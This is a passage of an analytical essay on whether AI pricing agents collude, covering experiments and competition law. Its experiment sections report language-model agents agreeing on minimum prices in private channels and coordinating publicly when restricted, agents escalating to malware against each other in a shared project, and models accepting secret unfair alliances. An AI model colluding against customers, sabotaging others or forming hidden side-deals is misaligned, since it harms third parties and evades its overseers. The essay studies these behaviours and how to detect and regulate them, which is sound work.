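The enforcement was weak. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times from different random starts, and the copies held a high price and made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four cases. In the pair they examined most closely, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the trained language models learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, because they hardly ever tried one.

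Nobody trained these agents to run a cartel. A software company might, for ordinary reasons, train a pricing delegate to match discounts and then sell it to several competing shops. The shops' delegates could then keep prices high and punish any shop that lowered its own.

The pair that ignored price cuts behaves like the unconditional Kantian players discussed earlier, and customers pay it as much as they pay the pair that enforces high prices. Keppo and colleagues say their experiments don't reveal why agents price high, and they argue that the prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them. Tran and Yu reply that the remedy depends on the cause. If agents misread their market, better software might bring prices down, but an enforced cartel may survive it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) makes a similar distinction, treating anti-competitive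 algorithmic pricing as the broad category and collusion as the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains high prices.

The test forces a price cut for only one round, so it would miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. The models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they tested in the pricing game at high reasoning effort. Their finding that prompted models rarely punish may not hold for stronger models, particularly since the strongest model they tested for pricing was the one that punished.

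### Agents that trade and bid

Tran and Yu ran the same test on agents that trade an asset. Each round, the traders privately learn what the asset is worth and place orders. A bigger order earns more at a given price, but it also moves the price against the traders. If a lone trader's best order is 1 per unit of value, two competing traders order 0.71 each. A cartel of two would order 0.53 each and earn an eighth more than the competing pair. The excluded party here is the market maker, the dealer on the other side of the trade.

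Tran and Yu found that Q-learning trading agents appeared to collude because of a flaw in how they learned. The agents scored 86% on the usual measure of collusion, where 0% is competition and 100% is a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one agent to trade more aggressively, it earned more and the other did not react. Agents that considered only the current round, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less aggressively. When an aggressive order lost money by bad luck, the agent stopped placing such orders and never learned that they were usually profitable. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu let the agents learn from what other orders would have earned.

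A Qwen3-0.6B agent that had trained against copies of itself earned as much as a cartel member would, but it placed the same orders when it traded alone. Language models without special training did not punish deviations either. Two of 140 tests showed a significant response, and chance alone would produce about three. Tran and Yu also let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per round. Around 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another or responded to a deviation.

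There is less evidence on auctions. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. Tran and Yu list the study among those reporting that agents coordinate, but also note that most evidence on colluding agents comes from outcomes. Their own test covers pricing and trading, so it is still unclear whether bidding agents would punish a member that stopped colluding.

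### High prices without threats

Prices can stay above the competitive level even when no seller threatens another and every seller maximises profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this, contrary to the standard economic intuition that such prices require either threats or a failure to maximise profit. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought this line of work to a wider audience.

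This can happen in a simple market where two sellers compete for one customer and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The customer will pay up to $10, production costs nothing and prices are in whole dollars. Each round, seller B tosses a coin and charges either $5 or $10, whatever seller A does. If A charges $4, it always makes the sale and earns $4. If A charges $9, it sells only when B charges $10, which is half the time, so it earns $4.50 on average. An algorithm that looks for the most profitable price will therefore settle on $9 for A. The customer then pays $5 or $9, an average of $7, although competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

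B earns $2.50 a round. It could earn more for a while by always charging $8, but A would soon learn to charge $7 and B would sell nothing. B's price never depends on what A did, so B is not threatening A. If someone forced A to cut its price, B would still set its own by tossing a coin.

A no-regret pricing algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best single price would have done against the same rival prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if seller A commits to any such algorithm, and seller B then chooses the lottery over prices that earns B the most, or nearly the most, prices end up close to the monopoly level. They also show that two strategies without explicit threats can form a Nash equilibrium with near-monopoly prices, so neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include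 such cases.

When both sellers use learning algorithms, prices can become competitive, but this may take a long time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes families of algorithms that provably reach the equilibrium of the single-round game. Where other algorithms have produced higher prices, it attributes them to learned tit-for-tat or to statistical mistakes. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with themselves in their winner-takes-all market and ran each pair for ten million rounds. Most pairs reached competitive prices, including 20 of the 21 that did not involve the UCB algorithm. But pairs in which neither algorithm used the rival's price typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there. At one price change an hour, that is almost 70 years, so a proof that prices eventually fall may offer customers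 little protection.

### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments show that off-the-shelf agents can hold prices far above the Nash level without being told to, and that small details of the setup can prevent it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real markets. One of the most common reasons real cartels fail is that outsiders enter and undercut them, which cannot happen in the pricing experiments because the number of sellers is fixed. Costs and demand also usually stay constant, which makes a rival's price cut easy to recognise. Other simplifications may make the experiments understate collusion. For example, the firms behind real delegates can talk to one another and may use much stronger models than those Lee tested. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to be out of date soon, since AI companies replace their models every few months. *Online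 Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning, the method used in the older experiments, is widespread in actual pricing.

Field studies of earlier kinds of pricing software have found signs of collusion. Lee cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that in local duopolies of German petrol stations, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One would expect this if the software jointly restrains competition. Lee also cites Musolff (2022), who found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

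One firm's software can also raise online prices on its own. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival gains little from a price cut because the program will still undercut it, so it may prefer to charge more. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in pricing algorithms* (2023), model firms that simply compete, but with technology that updates prices at different speeds. The faster firm charges less and earns more than the slower one, and according to Lee's summary, prices rise for all sellers.

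There is hardly any field evidence yet on language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using them for pricing too recently to have produced much public data. Future data will show prices and margins, as the German data do, but not what a delegate would have done if a rival had cut its price. Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the market. For a delegate already in use, they suggest building such a copy, or comparing what happens after a price cut in some markets with what happens in similar markets without a cut.

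## Does making agents more cooperative make them more collusive?

A developer might train agents to cooperate so that they share a network considerately. If the same agents later set prices, that training could make them better at colluding, since the two situations can have identical payoffs.

The obvious test is to put the same agents in a commons and in a market and compare what they do. None of the experiments below did this. The closest one trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas and then had them set prices.

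### Training an agent on a moral rule

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made two new versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. One learned to maximise its own payoff. The other learned a preference that economists call *homo moralis*, which mixes self-interest with a form of universalization:

utility = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the other player will probably do) + κ × (own payoff if the other player uses the same strategy)

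The weight κ ranges from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (Roemer's Kantian player, in a symmetric game). Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

In the two-player example from the beginning, suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will choose 3. Choosing 3 then earns 15.9 on average and choosing 4 earns 17.2, so a self-interested player chooses 4. But if both players made the same choice, 3 would earn each of them 18 and 4 would earn each 16. A moral player that gives these two calculations equal weight scores 3 at 16.95 and 4 at 16.6, so it chooses 3, whether it is fishing or selling.

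Each agent trained on 400 worked examples, which showed both the calculation and the resulting choice. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma between two players, with no customers involved. The payoffs varied, and the second player saw the first player's move. In at least four fifths of the examples, the right answer differed from what an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would choose, so general kindness was not enough for the moral agent to answer correctly.

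Lu and colleagues then paired each agent with a copy of itself in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. They tried two prompts, both of which asked for the highest long-run profit without mentioning collusion. One included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability, and the other included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

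The table shows how often each agent cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas and what it charged in the last 20 rounds. The consumer surplus comes from putting the average price into the market's demand formula. It would be 72 at the Nash price and 33 at the monopoly price.

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
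| Cooperates after the other player has | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Price, profitability prompt | $1.84 | $1.73 | $1.64 |
| Price, undercutting prompt | $1.53 | $1.47 | $1.44 |
| Consumer surplus, profitability prompt | 39 | 49 | 56 |
| Consumer surplus, undercutting prompt | 66 | 71 | 75 |

(The self-interested agent's perfect score as first mover is odd, because by its own stated beliefs it would have done better to defect. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this.)

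On this evidence, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma does not reliably predict pricing. Ordinary GPT-4o cooperated the most and charged the most, but the moral agent cooperated nearly as often and charged less than the agent trained on self-interest. Customers did best with the moral pair under both prompts, although under the profitability prompt they still lost about a fifth of the surplus that competition would have given them.

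The moral rule implies higher prices, so it should not be credited with this result. When a seller puts weight κ on the universalized payoff and faces a copy of itself, the earlier formula for the Nash price changes from cost plus μ/(1 − s) to cost plus μ/(1 − (1 + κ)s). The price is higher because the seller gives some weight to the case where its rival raises prices too, in which it would lose fewer customers. With κ at 0.5, the formula gives $1.71 for a single round. The moral pair should therefore have charged more than the self-interested pair, but it charged less under both prompts.

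Repeated play can support many different prices, so $1.71 is not a firm prediction. But $1.44 is hard to explain, because the two sellers together earn about 7% less at that price than at the Nash price. Neither self-interest nor a rule universalized only among sellers would lead to that. Lu and colleagues call the price consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalized. That could be right if the agent counted customers as part of "everyone", though nothing in its training examples would have taught it to. It may instead have learned a vaguer idea of behaving decently, or a habit of sticking to a price, since it changed its prices less than the others did. The result could also be due to chance, as each pair played only three runs of 300 rounds per prompt.

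The prompt mattered about as much as the training. Switching prompts changed the moral pair's price by 20 cents, and moral training lowered GPT-4o's price by the same amount under the profitability prompt. When a moral agent met a self-interested one under that prompt, they charged $1.68 and $1.66. Lu and colleagues think the moral agent's steadiness let its rival keep its price up and earn more. Unlike Tran and Yu, they did not force a price cut, so we don't know whether any of these agents would have punished one.

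### A warning about overfishing

Researchers have also tried universalization as a prompt, without any training. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that grows back unless they take too much. They fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture, or run factories that pollute. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same three scenarios with groups of five agents that all ran on the same model.

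As the agents decide how much to take, the universalization prompt warns them that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which is the most they can take sustainably, there will be less of the resource next month. According to the *Reproducibility Study*, the reasoning is that agents may fail to cooperate because they don't foresee the long-term consequences of their actions.

Despite its name, the prompt gives the agents information rather than a moral rule. Roemer's players work out which common action they would like best, whereas GovSim's agents learn what the limit is. A selfish agent can use that information too. As *Cooperate or Collapse* points out, even an agent that cares only about its own long-term reward has to leave something for later.

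The same kind of warning would be just as useful to a cartel. If the two sellers in the earlier example heard, truthfully, that the price will fall if they both sell more than 3 units, they would also learn the cartel's quota. GovSim has no price-setting scenario, so it cannot show whether agents that heed the warning about fish would heed the one about prices. It also counts cooperation as a success when the resource survives, so factory owners who all cut production would pass even if their customers had to pay more.

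### Agents that collude without being cooperative

Ordinary GPT-4o may already be unusually cooperative. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes tests of six language models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. When the models met only once and could not make agreements, GPT-4o was the only one that ever cooperated. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated.

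The little evidence there is suggests that newer models are no safer in markets, although they should be if collusion came from a cooperative disposition. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of its Claude agents. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) describes the pricing game, in which several agents had identical wholesale costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. They quickly agreed on minimum prices when given a private channel. When the researchers restricted communication, the agents kept coordinating through a public board and matched one another's prices to the cent.

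Matching prices alone would prove little, because competitors with the same costs may also end up at the same price. The agreed minimum price is much stronger evidence because it is explicit collusion, and the agents that agreed to it were instructed to look after themselves.

The sabotage happened in a different experiment, although headlines such as Knudsen's (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, mention the two together. Three Claude agents worked on the same software project with contradictory instructions, and none knew about the others. They often assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them and fought back with increasingly aggressive malware. Some realised their instructions were the problem, apologised, removed the malicious code and called in a human. According to Infobae, agents running on Mythos 5 made peace in 98% of cases, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tended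 to use force.

An agent that is good at negotiating truces could also be good at reaching price agreements, because both require it to work out what the others want and find terms they will all accept. One Mythos 5 agent proposed settling a dispute by criteria that looked neutral but favoured its own abilities. The 98% comes only from the software conflict, so it does not show whether Mythos 5 also agrees on prices more readily than the other two.

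Optimising for profit can also make coordination steadier. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers' agents the same strategic guidance and had another language model revise it after each round of trials. Tian told the reviser to improve the general strategy and not to use the guidance as a secret channel. After three revisions, the agents' prices were more stable and each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly level. These effects carried over to markets the reviser had not seen. But total profit did not rise significantly, so the revisions may have made the coordination more reliable without making it more expensive for customers.

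### Partners against everyone else

Even in a commons, some users can cooperate at the expense of others. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) used a version of Cleanup, a game in which four agents gather apples from an orchard. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, so some agent has to clean it instead of picking. Agents can also freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

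Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents a private advantage, either confidential messages or strategic advice, that they could share with one partner. In the standard offer, they told agents that this was secret and unfair to the others. Agents could decline without penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted both kinds at least 98% of the time, and some of them acknowledged the unfairness as they accepted.

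The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same advantage in neutral words, Qwen accepted the messages 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the messages 100% of the time and the advice 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused help that was openly available to every player on equal terms, so its refusals don't reliably show that it could tell fair help from unfair. The neutral wording is the more realistic test, because people who propose a cartel rarely describe it as unfair to customers.

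Instructions to win partly explain the acceptance. GPT-4.1 accepted the advice 100% of the time when instructed to maximise survival and points, but only 14% of the time without that instruction. Even without it, GPT-4.1 always accepted the messages. A partner could also stop an alliance by refusing. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the advice, and Claude declined every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

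Only four small open models went on to play the full games. Their alliances coordinated against the two excluded agents, and rewards became less equal. These experiments cannot show whether agents that take better care of the river are more likely to join an alliance, because all four models accepted every standard offer.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues change the conditions under which agents interact without changing the agents' goals. Their benchmark, CoopEval, compares several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. A score of 0 means the agents do as badly as if everyone defected, and 1 means they reach the cooperative outcome.

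| What the agents have | How it can support cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with a longer trail of past dealings | New partners see an agent's record and those of its earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, own record only | New partners see how the agent behaved recently | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, depending on who else does | 0.70 |
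| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation did well because agents can easily see what they change, while a reputation has to be interpreted. The ranking covers only one or two versions of each mechanism, and other versions might do better. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored above 0.99.

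A contract would work equally well for the two sellers in the earlier example. Suppose they agree that whoever chooses 4 pays 3 to the other. A seller who chooses 4 when the other chooses 3 now earns 17 instead of 20, and a seller who chooses 3 when the other chooses 4 earns 18 instead of 15, so each does better by choosing 3 whatever the other does. The citric acid cartel required firms over their quota to buy from firms under theirs, which served the same purpose.

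Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, then repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support that outcome in equilibrium. Fishers and sellers both prefer 18 each to 16 each, so the result applies to the cartel as well as the fishery.

None of the scores Tewolde reports includes effects on anyone outside the game. Two sellers who both chose 3 would get a perfect score of 1 on this scale, even though their customers would lose 14. Tewolde lists as ongoing work the question of whether these mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude against third parties.

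## Where does competition law draw the line?

When the two sellers in the earlier example limit themselves to 3 units each, their customers lose 14. The loss is the same whether the sellers agreed to do this or each learned that undercutting would start a price war. American and European law forbid the agreement but usually tolerate restraint without one. Courts first look at how the restraint came about, and in the clearest cases they never measure the harm.

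### What counts as an agreement

The main American provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which has outlawed contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Every contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court soon limited the section to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out how judges apply both requirements in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026).

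An agreement can exist without a document or conversation. Judges look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and they accept circumstantial evidence because outsiders can rarely get any other kind. Similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, so plaintiffs must also show what American courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit names three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

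The first two prove little when there are only a few sellers. Each seller can see the others' prices and expects them to match any cut, so it may keep its price high without any understanding with them. American courts regard that as independent conduct, which is why tacit collusion usually escapes liability. The distinction doesn't matter in the theory of repeated games, because a threat to go back to 4 works equally well whether or not the sellers have discussed it.

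An agreement between competitors not to undercut each other can break competition law even if software carries it out. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers on Amazon had made such an agreement. They programmed their repricing software to undercut every rival except each other, according to a law-firm briefing republished on Mondaq. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email, which left a written record of the arrangement.

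### Price fixing and other agreements

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, an American court uses one of two tests. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court conclusively presumes them to be unreasonable. The standard examples are agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. Defendants can't argue that their price was fair, or that they didn't always stick to it. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists the maximum penalties in a recent bid-rigging case as ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and $100 million for a company.

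Proof that the two sellers had agreed to supply 3 units each would therefore settle the case without a calculation of consumer surplus. This makes the rule simple to enforce and fairly easy to follow. The rule is also blunt. A pact among rival fishers to limit their catch has the same form, so it may need an exemption or a wider joint project to escape the presumption.

Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing harm to competition against benefits. The Supreme Court described three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers. The defendant can then offer a procompetitive reason for the restraint, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

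The doctrine of ancillary restraints helps courts choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. It dates to Judge William Howard Taft's 1898 opinion on a cartel of iron pipe makers. A naked restraint only stops rivals from competing. An ancillary restraint is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, so courts judge it under the rule of reason even if it would otherwise be illegal per se.

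Suppose two delivery companies share a data link. Their delegates could agree to limit how much traffic each sends, since the link would work badly without a limit. If they also agreed on delivery prices, sharing the link would not justify that agreement. Under the doctrine, the justification for a restraint depends on whether the shared project needs it, which the participants' payoffs alone don't show.

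### A fair share for consumers

European Union law has a similar structure. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of a full agreement. Authorities don't have to prove the effects of a restriction "by object", such as price fixing.

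Unlike the American per se rule, the treaty lets firms defend any agreement, though a price-fixing cartel has little hope of succeeding. Under Article 101(3) they must show that the agreement meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to these aims.
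- It does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted a fair share to mean that the agreement must leave the affected consumers no worse off on balance. The two sellers fail that test because the price rises from 4 to 6. Cost savings could offset such a rise, but their production already costs nothing. The fishers' customers pay the world price with or without the pact. The fishers also land 36 boxes instead of 32, could not sustain the larger catch without limiting fishing days, and leave plenty of competition in the world market. If Article 101(1) covered their pact at all, they would have a good case under each of the four conditions.

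The law distinguishes the fishery from the cartel by considering effects on people the payoff table leaves out. But firms have to meet the four conditions only if someone first proves an agreement, a decision or a concerted practice, so sellers who collude tacitly never have to show that their customers benefited.

### Delegates that nobody told to collude

Most of the agents in the pricing experiments, even the trained copies that punished price cuts, would probably fall outside these prohibitions because no person had agreed to anything. The Mondaq briefing concludes that Article 101 doesn't cover systems that learn to set high prices through reinforcement learning, without any human agreement or awareness.

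The CMA includes this among the ways AI could lead to coordinated prices. Its 2026 paper on agentic AI warns that interactions between competing firms' agents may weaken competition, according to a second briefing on Mondaq. The CMA also warns about "predictable agents", which react to market events so regularly that rivals can rely on their reactions. The British ban on anticompetitive agreements doesn't cover tacit coordination either. But the CMA can investigate a whole market without evidence of wrongdoing and impose remedies, such as ordering firms to sell parts of their business.

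Delegates that talk to one another are a harder case. The Claude agents that agreed on minimum prices in a private channel did what human cartel members do, though they had been instructed only to maximise their own profit. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation among competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. In the Commission's view, the firm remains liable for prices the algorithm determined.

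The comparison to a consultant matters because the EU's Court of Justice has limited when a client is liable for an independent adviser's collusion. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about bids to supply food to schools in Latvia, an outside adviser had prepared bids for several rivals. The court held that a client is liable if it directed or controlled the adviser, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A firm that deploys a bidding delegate after reading about such experiments would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

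In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said that intent lies in the human decision "to contribute to and rely on the system", whoever wrote the code. A manager who deploys an agent to coordinate with a competitor's agent therefore does not avoid liability. Ignorance of the law is not a defence either, because prosecutors need to prove only that the conduct was intentional. Glad also cites Aslihan Asil and Thomas Wollmann (2023), who think criminal liability is probable if an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager.

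None of this settles the case of a principal who asked only for profit and didn't know what its delegate was saying. Glad presented his remarks as questions, not as a theory for bringing charges. No court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*. A 2015 case involving them ended in a plea deal.

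### One pricing program for competing landlords

Enforcers have had more success where competitors use the same program. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2024. They alleged that landlords supplied confidential data, including the rents in signed leases, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the department filed a settlement whose terms appear in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025):

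- **Setting rents.** RealPage may not use competing owners' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent. A narrow exception helps buildings with less than two years of data of their own, and the borrowed data must come from outside the local area.
- **Training.** Nonpublic data from competing owners must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. The models may not identify geographic differences more finely than by state.
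- **Features.** Any cap on changes to the recommended rent must apply equally to increases and decreases. The software may not discourage landlords from overriding its advice.
- **Contact.** RealPage may not survey landlords for nonpublic data to use in recommending rents, or discuss pricing strategies at its user meetings.

Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reported that RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and will pay no penalty. But the settlement terms make it hard for landlords to use the software as a cartel would. Year-old data doesn't show whether a rival cut its rents last week, and landlords who can freely override a recommendation are less bound to a common plan.

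The settlement's terms do not restrict the use of public data, including advertised rents and discounts. In most of the pricing experiments, sellers' agents learned to keep prices high using only their rivals' posted prices. A delegate could obey every term of the settlement and still learn to do the same.

Several landlords have settled too. Courthouse News reports that a judge has approved the federal settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units. In June 2026 the court approved a $7 million settlement between LivCor, another large landlord, and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Other state claims, against RealPage and three landlords, are going ahead.

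A proposed July 2026 settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments for many different owners, goes further in some ways than the one with RealPage. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge's pricing software may not pool data even among the company's own clients, and the company may not agree with a competing manager on which pricing program to use. The department's complaint had alleged that Willow Bridge violated section 1 in two ways, by sharing confidential data and by agreeing with RealPage to align prices. Willow Bridge allegedly made that agreement by adopting RealPage's software while understanding its likely effect.

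California was one of two states that passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. Its law, AB 325, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. A lawsuit can proceed on plausible allegations of a conspiracy, even if the plaintiff doesn't allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The definition could cover a delegate that reads public prices, because it isn't limited to confidential data, but the ban still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

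New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further. It treats landlords as colluding if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that gathers and analyses data from several owners. This largely removes the need to prove that the landlords had an understanding with each other.

### Two groups of casino hotels

Without such a law, customers who sue still have to show that the competing firms using the software agreed with one another. Lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, the firms as the spokes, and the agreement among the firms as the rim. Each firm has a contract with the software company, but there is no price-fixing conspiracy among the firms without the rim.

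Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued over Cendyn's room-pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Bea wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Las Vegas hotels had not broken section 1 of the Sherman Act by independently buying licences to the same software. He added that they would undoubtedly have broken it by agreeing among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026.

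Three months later the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City guests' lawsuit proceed. The guests allege that the hotels fed current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures into the software, knew their competitors did the same, and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A casino hotel with empty rooms has a particular reason to cut its rates, because guests also spend money in the casino. The judges could think of no reason except collusion for the hotels to keep their rates high.

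At this stage judges must assume that the allegations are true. A trial would also have to deal with other explanations, such as inflation after the pandemic. Still, the ruling is the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). It conflicts with the Las Vegas decision less than it may seem, because the guests there had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* points out.

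The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The Third Circuit replied that the guests' allegations went much further, to a single hub that pooled confidential data and set prices for most of the market. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission: if a person may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

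The Justice Department has taken a similar view under both recent administrations. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) quotes the department's position that the per se rule can apply when competitors knowingly pool sensitive data in an algorithm they rely on, even if the algorithm only recommends prices. Glad was more careful about the Third Circuit's ruling in September 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that he stressed that the case was at an early stage and that criminal prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

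The safest inference is that delegates do not collude merely by running on the same model. Their principals are at risk if there is an understanding that each firm's confidential data will shape the others' prices. Glad noted that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could become a hub if competitors know this and give it confidential data.

### Should the law reach high prices without an agreement?

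The case for going further is that customers lose the same 14 however the price reached 6, which is why Keppo and colleagues object to high prices whatever their cause. Requiring an agreement was also more practical when collusion without one was difficult. The Third Circuit observes that human sellers in a concentrated market had to rely on ambiguous signals, whereas software can monitor prices in real time. The court agrees that existing antitrust doctrine may not be fully equipped for future developments.

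The best-known objection to banning tacit collusion is that firms could not obey the ban. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court would have to order sellers to set prices as if they didn't know how their rivals would react. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969 and thought courts could punish tacit collusion much like an ordinary cartel. By 2015, when he was a judge in a case about text message prices, he had moved closer to Turner's view. He argued that if tacit collusion were illegal, sellers wouldn't know what price they could safely charge. They might have to prove that their prices just covered their costs, and antitrust would turn into price regulation.

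Ignoring rivals' prices could hurt customers too, since sellers wouldn't see discounts they could match. A rule based on harm alone would also catch firms that had made a mistake, as Lee's overpriced GPT sellers did. Better software can even make cartels less stable. The Third Circuit cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut each other when customers will pay high prices.

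Delegates weaken one part of Turner's objection because investigators can examine their pricing rules, unlike a manager's thoughts. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms, particularly those that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. A firm could still respond to its rivals' prices, as long as its delegate didn't punish a price cut. Investigators could use Tran and Yu's forced price cut to distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response.

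Such a rule would need a margin for error, since shops often match a competitor's price in full for ordinary reasons. It would also miss the pair of trained copies that never reacted to a price cut and the seller that tossed a coin, though both kept prices high. A ban on punishment is easier to obey than a ban on high prices, but it protects fewer customers.

The British power to investigate markets could deal with some of the remaining cases, because the CMA can order a remedy without deciding that anyone did wrong. It could limit what sellers' delegates see or how often they change prices, then check whether customers pay less. This avoids punishing a firm for something its delegate learned by accident, but it gives the firm little reason to look for the problem before the authority does.

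## Which criterion separates cooperation from collusion?

Competition law usually prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so it rarely covers delegates that learn to keep prices high without one. Anyone who wants delegates to share a network considerately but not to fix prices needs another criterion.

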